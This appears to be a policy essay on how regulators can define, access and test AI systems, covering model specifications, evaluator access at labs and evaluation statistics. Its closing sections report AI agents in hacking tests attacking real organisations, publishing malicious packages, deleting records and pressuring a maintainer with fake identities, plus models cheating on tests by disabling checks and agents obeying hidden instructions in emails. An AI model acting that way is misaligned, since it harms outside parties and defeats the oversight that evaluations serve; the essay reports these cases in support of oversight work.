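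Designation lets officials name a model or company that falls below a numerical threshold. The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if it is as capable as models above that threshold, considering factors such as test results and the number of users. This approach is the most flexible and the easiest to abuse. A developer may learn of its duties only after training the model, and will probably challenge the decision in court.

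Compute still makes sense as an early warning. A developer planning a training run above a fairly low compute threshold would notify the regulator, which is a small burden for a small company. Capability tests would then decide whether the heavier duties apply, and the regulator could designate a model like Kaplan's efficient ones if necessary. Revenue would affect only fees and the amount of paperwork.

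### Whose intention counts?

After choosing a system to control, the regulator has to know what "working as intended" means for it. Developers increasingly define this themselves in published model specifications, which describe how a model should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, ranks the company's own rules above the instructions of a business that builds on the model, and the business's instructions above the user's.

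An inspector can test a system against a specification that the developer wrote before anything went wrong, but specifications have no settled form. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, a paper from the Safe AI Forum, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance on how to write them. The paper offers a taxonomy, advice on writing and implementing a specification, and recommendations to governments and companies. It also lists eight open problems, so a regulator that required specifications now would be standardising a practice that is still being developed.

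If a regulator fines developers for departing from their own specifications, developers will write vaguer ones. To prevent this, the regulator would need to prescribe some minimum content, such as what the model must refuse, whose instructions take priority, and what it should do when instructions conflict.

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act relies mainly on "intended purpose", which means the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Including sales material is sensible, because otherwise a company could advertise a tool for diagnosing patients and then claim in the manual that it wasn't meant for diagnosis. The Act also requires providers of these systems to consider misuse that they could reasonably foresee.

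Companies define both the specification and the intended purpose. Both can leave out some of the public's interests, especially those of people who never chose to use the system.

Suppose a retailer deploys an agent whose documented purpose is to answer customers' questions and process refund requests. The model's specification requires it to answer honestly and follow lawful business instructions. The retailer tells it not to mention refunds unless the customer does. A customer with a broken kettle, who doesn't know that she is legally entitled to a refund, asks how to repair it. The agent gives her accurate advice, and she buys a spare part. The agent has complied with the specification and served its documented purpose, but it has also helped the retailer keep money that the customer could have claimed. Telling her about the refund would have left her better off but violated the specification.

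A regulator should settle such conflicts by starting from existing law, rather than deciding case by case what the public would want. Here it can take consumer law as the minimum and publish a requirement that an agent tell customers about a legal remedy when they report a fault to it. Above that minimum, the stated purpose should determine what the system has to achieve, and the specification can serve as evidence of how the model will behave in situations the purpose doesn't cover. The retailer can decide much of the rest, such as the agent's tone.

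### From a vague aim to a testable requirement

Two inspectors could read the same log and disagree about whether the agent "stays within its authority." For the refund agent, a regulator and the retailer might make this requirement testable as follows.

1. Fix the object. The requirement applies to a named version of the agent, with the model, instructions and tools it has on a stated date. Here the tools are the order database, which it can only read, and the payment system, through which it can issue refunds.
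2. Write down the authority and who grants it. The retailer allows refunds of up to $100 in total per order, to the original card, within 30 days of delivery.
3. Describe a breach in terms of recorded actions. An inspector can't see whether the agent "respects" a limit, but can see a refund of $140, two refunds of $70 on one order, or a payment to a different card. Asking another agent to make the payment counts as a breach too.
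4. Say what the agent must do at the limit. It has to stop and pass the case to an employee. Looking for another route is a breach even if the attempt fails.
5. List the conditions. The limits have to hold when customers lie or plead, when the payment system returns errors, and when an email contains hidden instructions addressed to the agent.
6. Choose a tolerable failure rate. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the agent would again need about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,750 if the rules allowed one breach.
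7. Add a minimum for usefulness, or an agent that refuses every refund will pass. It might have to complete at least 95% of valid requests without help.

The result might read:

> This version of the agent, with the listed tools, must not issue, arrange or attempt a refund outside the retailer's written limits in more than 1 in 1,000 cases under the listed conditions. It must pass cases beyond those limits to an employee and complete at least 95% of valid requests.

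Writing the requirement also shows which parts of it shouldn't depend on the model. The payment system can reject any refund above $100, which is much more reliable than training an agent to stay within that limit. Hidden instructions are harder to block this way, so the part of the requirement that covers them needs most of the testing.

Precise limits capture only some of the original, vaguer aim. An agent could stay within every written limit and still persuade an employee to raise those limits. The regulator can add a rule about that once somebody notices, but its list of rules will always be incomplete. It should therefore keep the vague aim in the text as a duty on the company, and use the precise limits for tests.

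### Agents and the problem of many hands

Product rules suit products that are finished when they leave the factory. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the EU AI Act rests on three assumptions that fit such products: that a system's boundaries can be identified when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the supply chain has a clear role. All three assumptions hold less well for AI agents.

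Anthropic's experiments with a shop run by its Claude model illustrate the point about stable risks. The agent stocked an office vending machine and set the prices. At first it lost money, selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked. With better models and a second agent as its "CEO", it did much better in Anthropic's offices. But when the same system was moved to the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. An inspector who had approved it on its record at Anthropic would have been wrong within weeks, although nobody had changed the product. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, consistent and robust. Gardhouse and colleagues consider these poor measures of an agent's performance, though they think robustness comes closest to what matters.

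*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* traces the difficulty to what it calls solution autonomy, in which a person sets the goal but the agent chooses the means and can recruit other AI systems to help. The system may therefore gain new parts within days, from a supplier the user has never heard of.

Several companies then share responsibility. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how a customer will use it. The firm that adapts it for a particular job is often smaller and less expert, though it makes many of the choices that lead to harm. The business that uses it understands the job best but may not know about faults that others found earlier. Suppliers sometimes keep weaknesses confidential. Forcing every company to disclose what it knows would still not reveal every weakness, because some go unnoticed by all suppliers and others arise only when several components work together.

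In a hypothetical case, the refund agent pays $400 to a fraudster because a translation agent it recruited for a foreign-language email passed on a hidden instruction. The developer knew that its model sometimes obeys such instructions. A software firm had connected the payment system without a cap, and the retailer had set a $100 limit but never checked that anything enforced it. A law that blamed only the retailer would punish the company with the least technical control. If the law blamed only the developer, it would ignore the missing cap, which was the cheapest problem to fix.

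*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes to keep the business that uses the system primarily responsible, while giving the other companies duties that match their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This is fairer than holding only one company responsible, though it gives each company an incentive to blame the others. A written requirement can reduce these disputes if it names the company responsible for meeting each clause. The software firm would be responsible for the cap, the developer for resistance to hidden instructions, and the retailer for the limits themselves. Someone must also be responsible for agents that join during the work, preferably whoever controls the list of tools and agents that the refund agent may call on, because the translation agent's supplier may not know that the retailer exists.

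## Getting access to the system and to the evidence

A written requirement for a refund agent is only useful if someone outside the retailer can test the agent on several thousand cases or read its records of real payments. A regulator's access can range from reading companies' reports to having its staff work beside their engineers. Deeper access lets the regulator answer more questions, but it also gives more valuable secrets to people who might fail to protect them.

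Governments are still building this capacity. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, interface's summary of a paper by more than 30 experts, treats access as a separate problem from assessment, since officials can have access to a model without a reliable way to assess it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* points out that many regulators have never had to inspect an algorithm, and finds gaps in their legal powers and skills.

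### Documents and the public product

Documents are the easiest evidence to get. They include test reports, safety policies and the developer's argument that a release is safe enough. A careful reader can find faults in that argument without access to the model. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, did this with part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) found that the report relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and overly coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the report.

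An inspector working from documents can spot a contradiction, but not a test that nobody mentioned. Seeing what the company has removed helps. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, so the reviewers knew what had been withheld from the public. Documents can also leak, and an honest list of a model's known weaknesses would be very useful to an attacker.

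A regulator can also query the released product as any customer can, without needing anyone's permission. Amazon's researchers found the bypass in Fable 5 this way. Such queries show what ordinary users and outside attackers can get from the system. But refusals are hard to interpret, because the tester sees much the same message whether the model is unable to do the task, has learned to decline it, or never received the request because a filter stopped it.

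The company may also recognise the tester. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official laboratory test and cut their emissions only while it was running, which came to light after researchers measured the cars on ordinary roads. A developer could similarly give a known government account a more cautious version of its model. There's no evidence in these cases that any developer has done this, but a regulator can guard against it cheaply by buying some of its access under another name.

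### Behind the safeguards

To assess the risk of serious misuse, a regulator needs to query a version of the model without its filters and trained refusals. Suppose a tester who has only the released product finds that the model completes 2 of 100 hacking tasks. The tester can't tell whether the model is bad at hacking or its safeguards are stopping it. If it completes 3 with the safeguards off, it is bad at hacking, and a criminal who stole it would gain little. If it completes 60, the public is relying almost entirely on the safeguards.

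Criminals would also like an account with access to the unprotected version, so evaluators are a natural target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its API keys, the passwords that let programs query a model, and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. The stolen key worked only on public models, and METR believes that nobody got any sensitive information. Losing a key to a model without safeguards would have been far more dangerous. The tests themselves can also do damage. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a test with reduced safeguards.

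These queries can't show how often an agent exceeded its refund limit last month, so the regulator also needs logs of real use, preferably with the model's full written reasoning. Developers often show customers only a summary of the reasoning, partly because competitors could use the full text to train their own models. Logs can show how common a failure is and what happened just before it, but not events that the company chose not to record or has deleted, and the reasoning may leave out the true cause.

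The main risk of sharing logs is to users, who tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and legal problems. A regulator can ask for a random sample with the names removed. That protects most people, but removing details can also hide misuse, such as when someone who asks a chatbot to write a letter from a bank doesn't work for the bank.

### Weights, training data and staff

Inspectors who have a model's weights can record its activations and test how easily further training removes its refusals. They can also use a digital fingerprint of the weights file to check whether a company is running the model they approved. They still can't read directly from the weights why the model behaves as it does.

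Weights are the most dangerous thing to share, because anyone who copies them has the model permanently. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. So it's usually better for inspectors to send their tests to the developer's computers and take away only the results, though they then have to trust that those computers are running the right model. Special hardware might eventually confirm which model is running and let outsiders test it without seeing the weights, but interface describes such uses as largely unproven.

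Training data can reveal whether a model had already seen the questions in a test, or whether the developer really removed instructions for making pathogens. Nobody can read all of it. A set of 15 trillion tokens is roughly 11 trillion words, which would take one person over 80,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without stopping. Inspectors have to search and sample, so it's much easier to show that something is present than that it's absent. The data is also a trade secret, and may contain personal information and copyrighted books.

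The deepest access is to staff and to the company's own use of its models. Employees know which tests nobody ran and which results caused an argument. They also work with unreleased models. Inspectors can learn from interviews where to look, but people misremember, and some are loyal to their employer or afraid of it. Employees also know about plans for future models, which competitors would probably value more than anything in the documents.

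### What EU officials can demand

The EU has the clearest legal powers. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documents that the Act requires developers to keep, along with anything else it needs to judge whether they are complying. The AI Office may talk to the developer first, in what the Act calls a structured dialogue. The formal request must give its legal basis and purpose, list the information wanted, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A panel of independent scientists can ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its own work.

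Article 92 covers the model itself. After consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states, the AI Office can evaluate a model in either of two situations:

- The information it obtained under Article 91 isn't enough to judge compliance.
- It wants to investigate systemic risks from one of the most capable models, particularly after the scientific panel has raised an alert.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It can request access through an API or by other suitable technical means, including access to source code.

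This wording clearly allows queries to a model, and probably also queries without safeguards. Access to weights is less certain, because Article 92 doesn't name them and a developer would have good reason to fight such a request in court. Neither article mentions stationing officials in a company's offices. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models that a company places on the European market, so EU regulators have the least power over models that a laboratory uses only internally.

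Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described the change as making Brussels the world's top AI regulator. But the first formal step was a set of written questions, which the AI Office sent to developers on August 24 under the heading "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got further questions about their duties under Article 55, which include testing their models and reporting serious incidents.

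Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models, recalls that supervision before August was very cooperative. He takes the requests as a sign that the grace period is over. The AI Office now expects a company to have its documents ready and to have either signed the EU's voluntary code of practice or found another way to comply.

The Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. These may be as useful as the requests, because a developer controls how it answers an official letter but not what its customers or engineers report.

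### Voluntary access in the UK

The UK's AISI relies on companies to provide their models voluntarily because it has no power to compel them. It had still tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Companies get free testing and suggested improvements from experts, and they may well tell AISI more than they would tell a regulator that could fine them.

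A company can ignore what an outside tester finds. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records an exchange in the House of Lords about Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models. A peer said that AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch, including weaknesses that might have let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances. Anthropic, the peer said, released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models before launch, but the exchange doesn't make clear how much Anthropic had fixed by then. AISI had no legal power to delay the release, and the peer wanted to give it that power.

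Another government can also interrupt access. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), access resumed after 17 days. They conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted, and suggest that it put more effort into work that doesn't depend on that access. A different Commons committee had already warned in July that the UK might not be able to count on its allies for important technology. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that the committee based this warning on US restrictions affecting models from Anthropic and then OpenAI.

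In October the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long inquiry into AI safety. It first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns, and then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, as it announced in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

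The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed in November. It praises AISI but lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Half of them concern what the government is able to find out:

- It has no statutory power to get access to models.
- Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
- Developers don't have to provide evidence of safety before release.
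- They don't have to report incidents.
- Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The other gaps are no agreed definitions of acceptable harm, weak controls on training and on models in internal use, no power to restrict or halt a model, too few safeguards for releases that a developer can't reverse, and inadequate liability and redress.

The committee is right that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release. A statute wouldn't fully guarantee it either, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and, as the committee notes, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could forbid a company to sell a model in Britain until AISI had tested it. But if the US government then told the company to delay giving AISI access, a 17-day gap in testing would become a 17-day delay for everyone in Britain. That delay may be worth accepting for a dangerous model, and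 the prospect of lost sales would give developers a reason to press the US government to allow the testing. A sensible law would probably set a minimum level of access and leave room for companies to offer more.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR had closer access to a developer's internal work than most regulators have ever had. Its task was to estimate how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Faster research matters to regulators because it leaves less time to notice and correct a dangerous model.

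The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed employees about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They also received scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

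METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. In the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability scale had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.

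METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It considered this figure substantially uncertain, but was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material, which they did. The report states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow future research. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers go faster.

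It's a serious reason, since publishing how to speed up research might make the underlying problem worse. But it applies to almost any good evidence on this question, and the company with the most at stake decided where to apply it. Redactions needn't be so damaging. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the redactions didn't remove anything important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

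Readers of the November assessment can check part of it by collecting the scores of released models and fitting a trend to them. Mowshowitz accepts that those scores could reflect a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in the rate. He thinks the scores of internal models rule that out, but nobody outside can test those models. Readers can also see that METR's answer ranges from 1.1, almost no acceleration, to 2.9, nearly a tripling, depending on the method. They have to trust METR's judgement that "about 2" is the best estimate. Even the hidden evidence may not settle the matter, since METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

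The process also gives some reasons for caution. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. A regulator with legal powers could have insisted on the compute check and wouldn't have needed the company's permission to return.

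Even so, the access corrected the public record. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Readers of the public version alone could not have known that the estimate was so close to 2. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

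### When employees talk to evaluators

Evaluators depend on employees who feel free to answer their questions. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported that month. The company said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

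The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, including secrets about safety. But an engineer who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs will probably hesitate to answer an evaluator's question, even if all three broke a rule. A law could reduce the doubt by naming the evaluators employees may speak to, specifying what employees may disclose, and forbidding retaliation against those who stay within these limits.

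OpenAI's later agreements with evaluators deal with the problem differently. On November 16 it signed up four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Under its terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest to it, Apollo can say so.

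This protects OpenAI from rumours, and a published refusal would at least alert readers. It also lets the company keep an employee's account out of the report when no document supports it, which is often when a witness is most valuable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. He says former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

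### Should government evaluators move in?

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, to close the gap between the company's understanding of its systems and the evaluators'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, though Anthropic can still require some redactions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation that would put evaluators inside frontier laboratories.

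Governments could station their own officials at AI laboratories, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long done with resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. The argument for doing this is strongest for models in internal use, because a laboratory can run a model for months before there is a product to test or a report to read. A resident inspector can notice within days that a team has switched off a monitor, which an official in another city might not read about until the next quarter. Short visits have already found problems with monitoring. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on an exercise at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the system in use. METR hasn't verified this, but a resident inspector could have.

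Officials would also have legal backing that private evaluators lack. METR is funded by donations rather than fees and publishes its conflicts of interest, but it depends on companies for access to their models. If a law gave residents their access, a company couldn't cancel a check halfway through. Residents could also read an unredacted report and brief ministers on it. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version of METR's assessment, which would be unnecessary if a government evaluator had already read it.

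There are substantial arguments against resident inspectors, who may come to see things as the company does or hope for a job there. Bank supervisors know this problem well. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. Segarra said that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank. The Fed denied this. Governments can limit the danger by rotating residents regularly, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, and by having someone who has never worked at the company review their findings.

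Security is harder to judge. Six more people add little risk at a company with thousands of employees. The greater risk is at the evaluator's own office, which may hold secrets from several competing developers and so be a better target than any one of them. Developers would also worry that a government resident might pass what they learn to an intelligence agency or a national competitor. A European official in a San Francisco laboratory would raise that suspicion in Washington, and the dispute over AISI's access suggests that the White House would act on it.

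Being present in an AI laboratory also doesn't guarantee that an official will understand what is happening there. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. A nuclear inspector has a list of temperatures and pressures to check, but an official in an AI laboratory would often have to recognise a problem that nobody has yet defined, and would need to be nearly as skilled as the engineers to do it.

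Resident government evaluators seem worth trying at the few companies with the most capable internal models, and hard to justify elsewhere. Their powers matter more than their presence on site. They should be able to choose their own questions, send an unredacted report to the regulator, and say publicly when they disagree with the company. The company could propose redactions to the public version, but someone else should decide whether to accept them.

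## Testing whether a system operates as intended

Suppose a retailer and its regulator have agreed that the refund agent may breach its limits in no more than 1 in 1,000 cases. Checking whether it meets that requirement takes an evaluation, which is a structured test whose result counts for or against a stated claim. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the most widely agreed procedure. The nine countries and the European Union that make up the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed the document in July.

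The guidance is narrower than a regulator would like, because it mostly covers automatically graded tests of what a model can do. It leaves out agents, how a model tends to behave, attacks on safeguards, and the interpretation of results. The Network adds that many of the practices also apply to agents, though UK AISI (2026) reports that members were still raising open questions about testing agents when they met in Seoul that month. The steps are nonetheless in a sensible order, and most of them apply to the refund agent.

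### From a claim to a score

Evaluators start by writing down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They need a claim that a test result could contradict, such as the refund agent's written requirement. "The agent is safe" is too vague for any result to contradict. The Network also asks evaluators to state what the claim leaves out and to measure each skill separately. For example, the agent might pay a wrongful refund because it misread a foreign-language email or because it ignored its limit, and the two faults need different repairs.

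Next, the evaluators choose tasks. There are many public benchmarks, but evaluators should read the questions instead of trusting the title. A model trained on the questions will score higher than its ability warrants. No public benchmark matches one retailer's refund policy, so the tasks here would probably come from old customer requests, with cases added for rare conditions, such as payment system errors. The Singapore AI Safety Institute likewise stresses that tests of a deployed system must fit its setting and reflect how real users talk to it.

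Before the main test, evaluators adjust the instructions, tools and computing budget until the model shows the ability they want to measure. Without this step, called elicitation, a low score may only mean that the prompt was bad. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a completed task is stronger evidence than a failed one, because it proves the system can do at least that much. AISI has found that raising the usual cap on an agent's computing budget changes the agent's measured capability and how fast the best models appear to be improving.

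The Network says that adjusting the prompt on the same questions that produce the final score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70% to 80% of the full set, and keeping the remaining 20% to 30% unseen until the end. With 1,000 refund cases, that might leave about 250 for the final test, far too few to support a claim about a rate of 1 in 1,000. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a regulator interested in rare failures should fix the size of the final set first. The regulator should also test the agent with the settings customers will get, because the claim is about ordinary performance rather than the model's best.

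Evaluators then run a small batch to catch bugs before they pay for the full test. They keep complete logs and record the model version, the settings, whether the safeguards were on, and which company hosted the model. Hosting matters because some providers run a compressed copy that performs worse than the original.

A program can easily check whether an agent issued a $140 refund by reading the payment log. Another AI model usually judges whether the agent gave the customer a fair explanation, and people should mark a sample of the same answers to see whether they agree with it. The choice of metric can also change the result greatly. If an agent completes a task in 10% of attempts, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. That figure suits a hacking test, because a criminal can try ten times, but it would be misleading for customer service, where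 the agent needs to succeed the first time.

Someone also has to read the test transcripts, because a model that cheats may get a high score for an ability it lacks. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. According to the Network, typical forms of cheating include looking up the answers online and disabling the checks that would record a failure.

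### What 3,000 clean trials show

The figure of 3,000 clean trials comes from a short calculation. If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, the evaluator needs enough trials to make that probability 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p* when *p* is small.

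The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. An agent that fails once in 1,000 cases would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. The probability that an agent that passes is good enough also depends on how many bad agents are submitted for testing, so a pass doesn't mean that this probability is 95%.

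| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day at that rate, with 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 100 |

Whether 100,000 failures a day is acceptable depends on what each failure does. A regulator could tolerate 100,000 clumsy sentences from an assistant, but not 100,000 payments to the wrong account. The cost of testing rises in proportion to the rarity of the failure being ruled out. At a dollar per trial, the trials in the bottom row of the table would cost about $3 million, which a large developer could afford. Long tasks are harder to test because of the time they take. Anthropic describes cybersecurity tests in which a single run took between about 10 and 34 hours, and 3 million ten-hour runs would add up to more than 3,400 years of running time.

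Aviation regulators expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers don't show this through test flights alone, which would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure. Instead, engineers analyse the parts and add backups that fail for different reasons. This works because they understand the parts, and regulators don't have that understanding of neural networks.

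Real trials also break the assumptions behind the formula. Suppose the 3,000 refund trials come from 100 scripts, each run 30 times. Runs of the same script tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than 3,000 different customers would. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of runs per script and ρ is the correlation between them. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 reduces 3,000 trials to about 770, and the failure rate that they can rule out rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 260. Writing new scripts helps much more than repeating old ones.

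Running more trials won't reveal failures in situations the test leaves out. If 1% of real emails contain hidden instructions and the agent obeys one in ten of those, it fails on one email in 1,000, even if it handles every other email correctly. An evaluator whose scripts include no such emails will see none of these failures, however many trials they run.

### When the test does the damage

Anthropic missed a case of this kind in its own tests. Before release, Anthropic regularly gives its models hacking exercises in which they must retrieve hidden data from a fictional company's network. An outside partner built some of these exercises and told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems as a result.

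In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a real security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model stopped when it finally concluded that its surroundings were real, but it continued in most of Anthropic's later reruns.

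In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the targets as simulated in their written reasoning. It withdrew that explanation after a closer look. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly continued anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what it wrote. Regulators therefore have good reason to treat a company's first incident report as provisional.

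Anthropic also had to correct its search for incidents. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, then discovered that it had left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. None of them had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real.

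UK AISI's own testing went wrong in the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models and later found that, in ten of the runs, models had taken 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

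AISI wanted to learn what a capable attacker could do, so this time it deliberately gave the agents internet access and had the developers' misuse filters turned off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear solvable only if the agent exceeded its limits. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it did not monitor the test live. Its general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on July 28, three days after it began, and staff shut down the runs within an hour.

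Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) as affected. If the runs had been independent trials, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 35%. But one agent had left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Because the runs influenced one another, the interval should be even wider.

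UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by October 1 it had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them, and was able to resume most of its testing. Internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) sets out the principle that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

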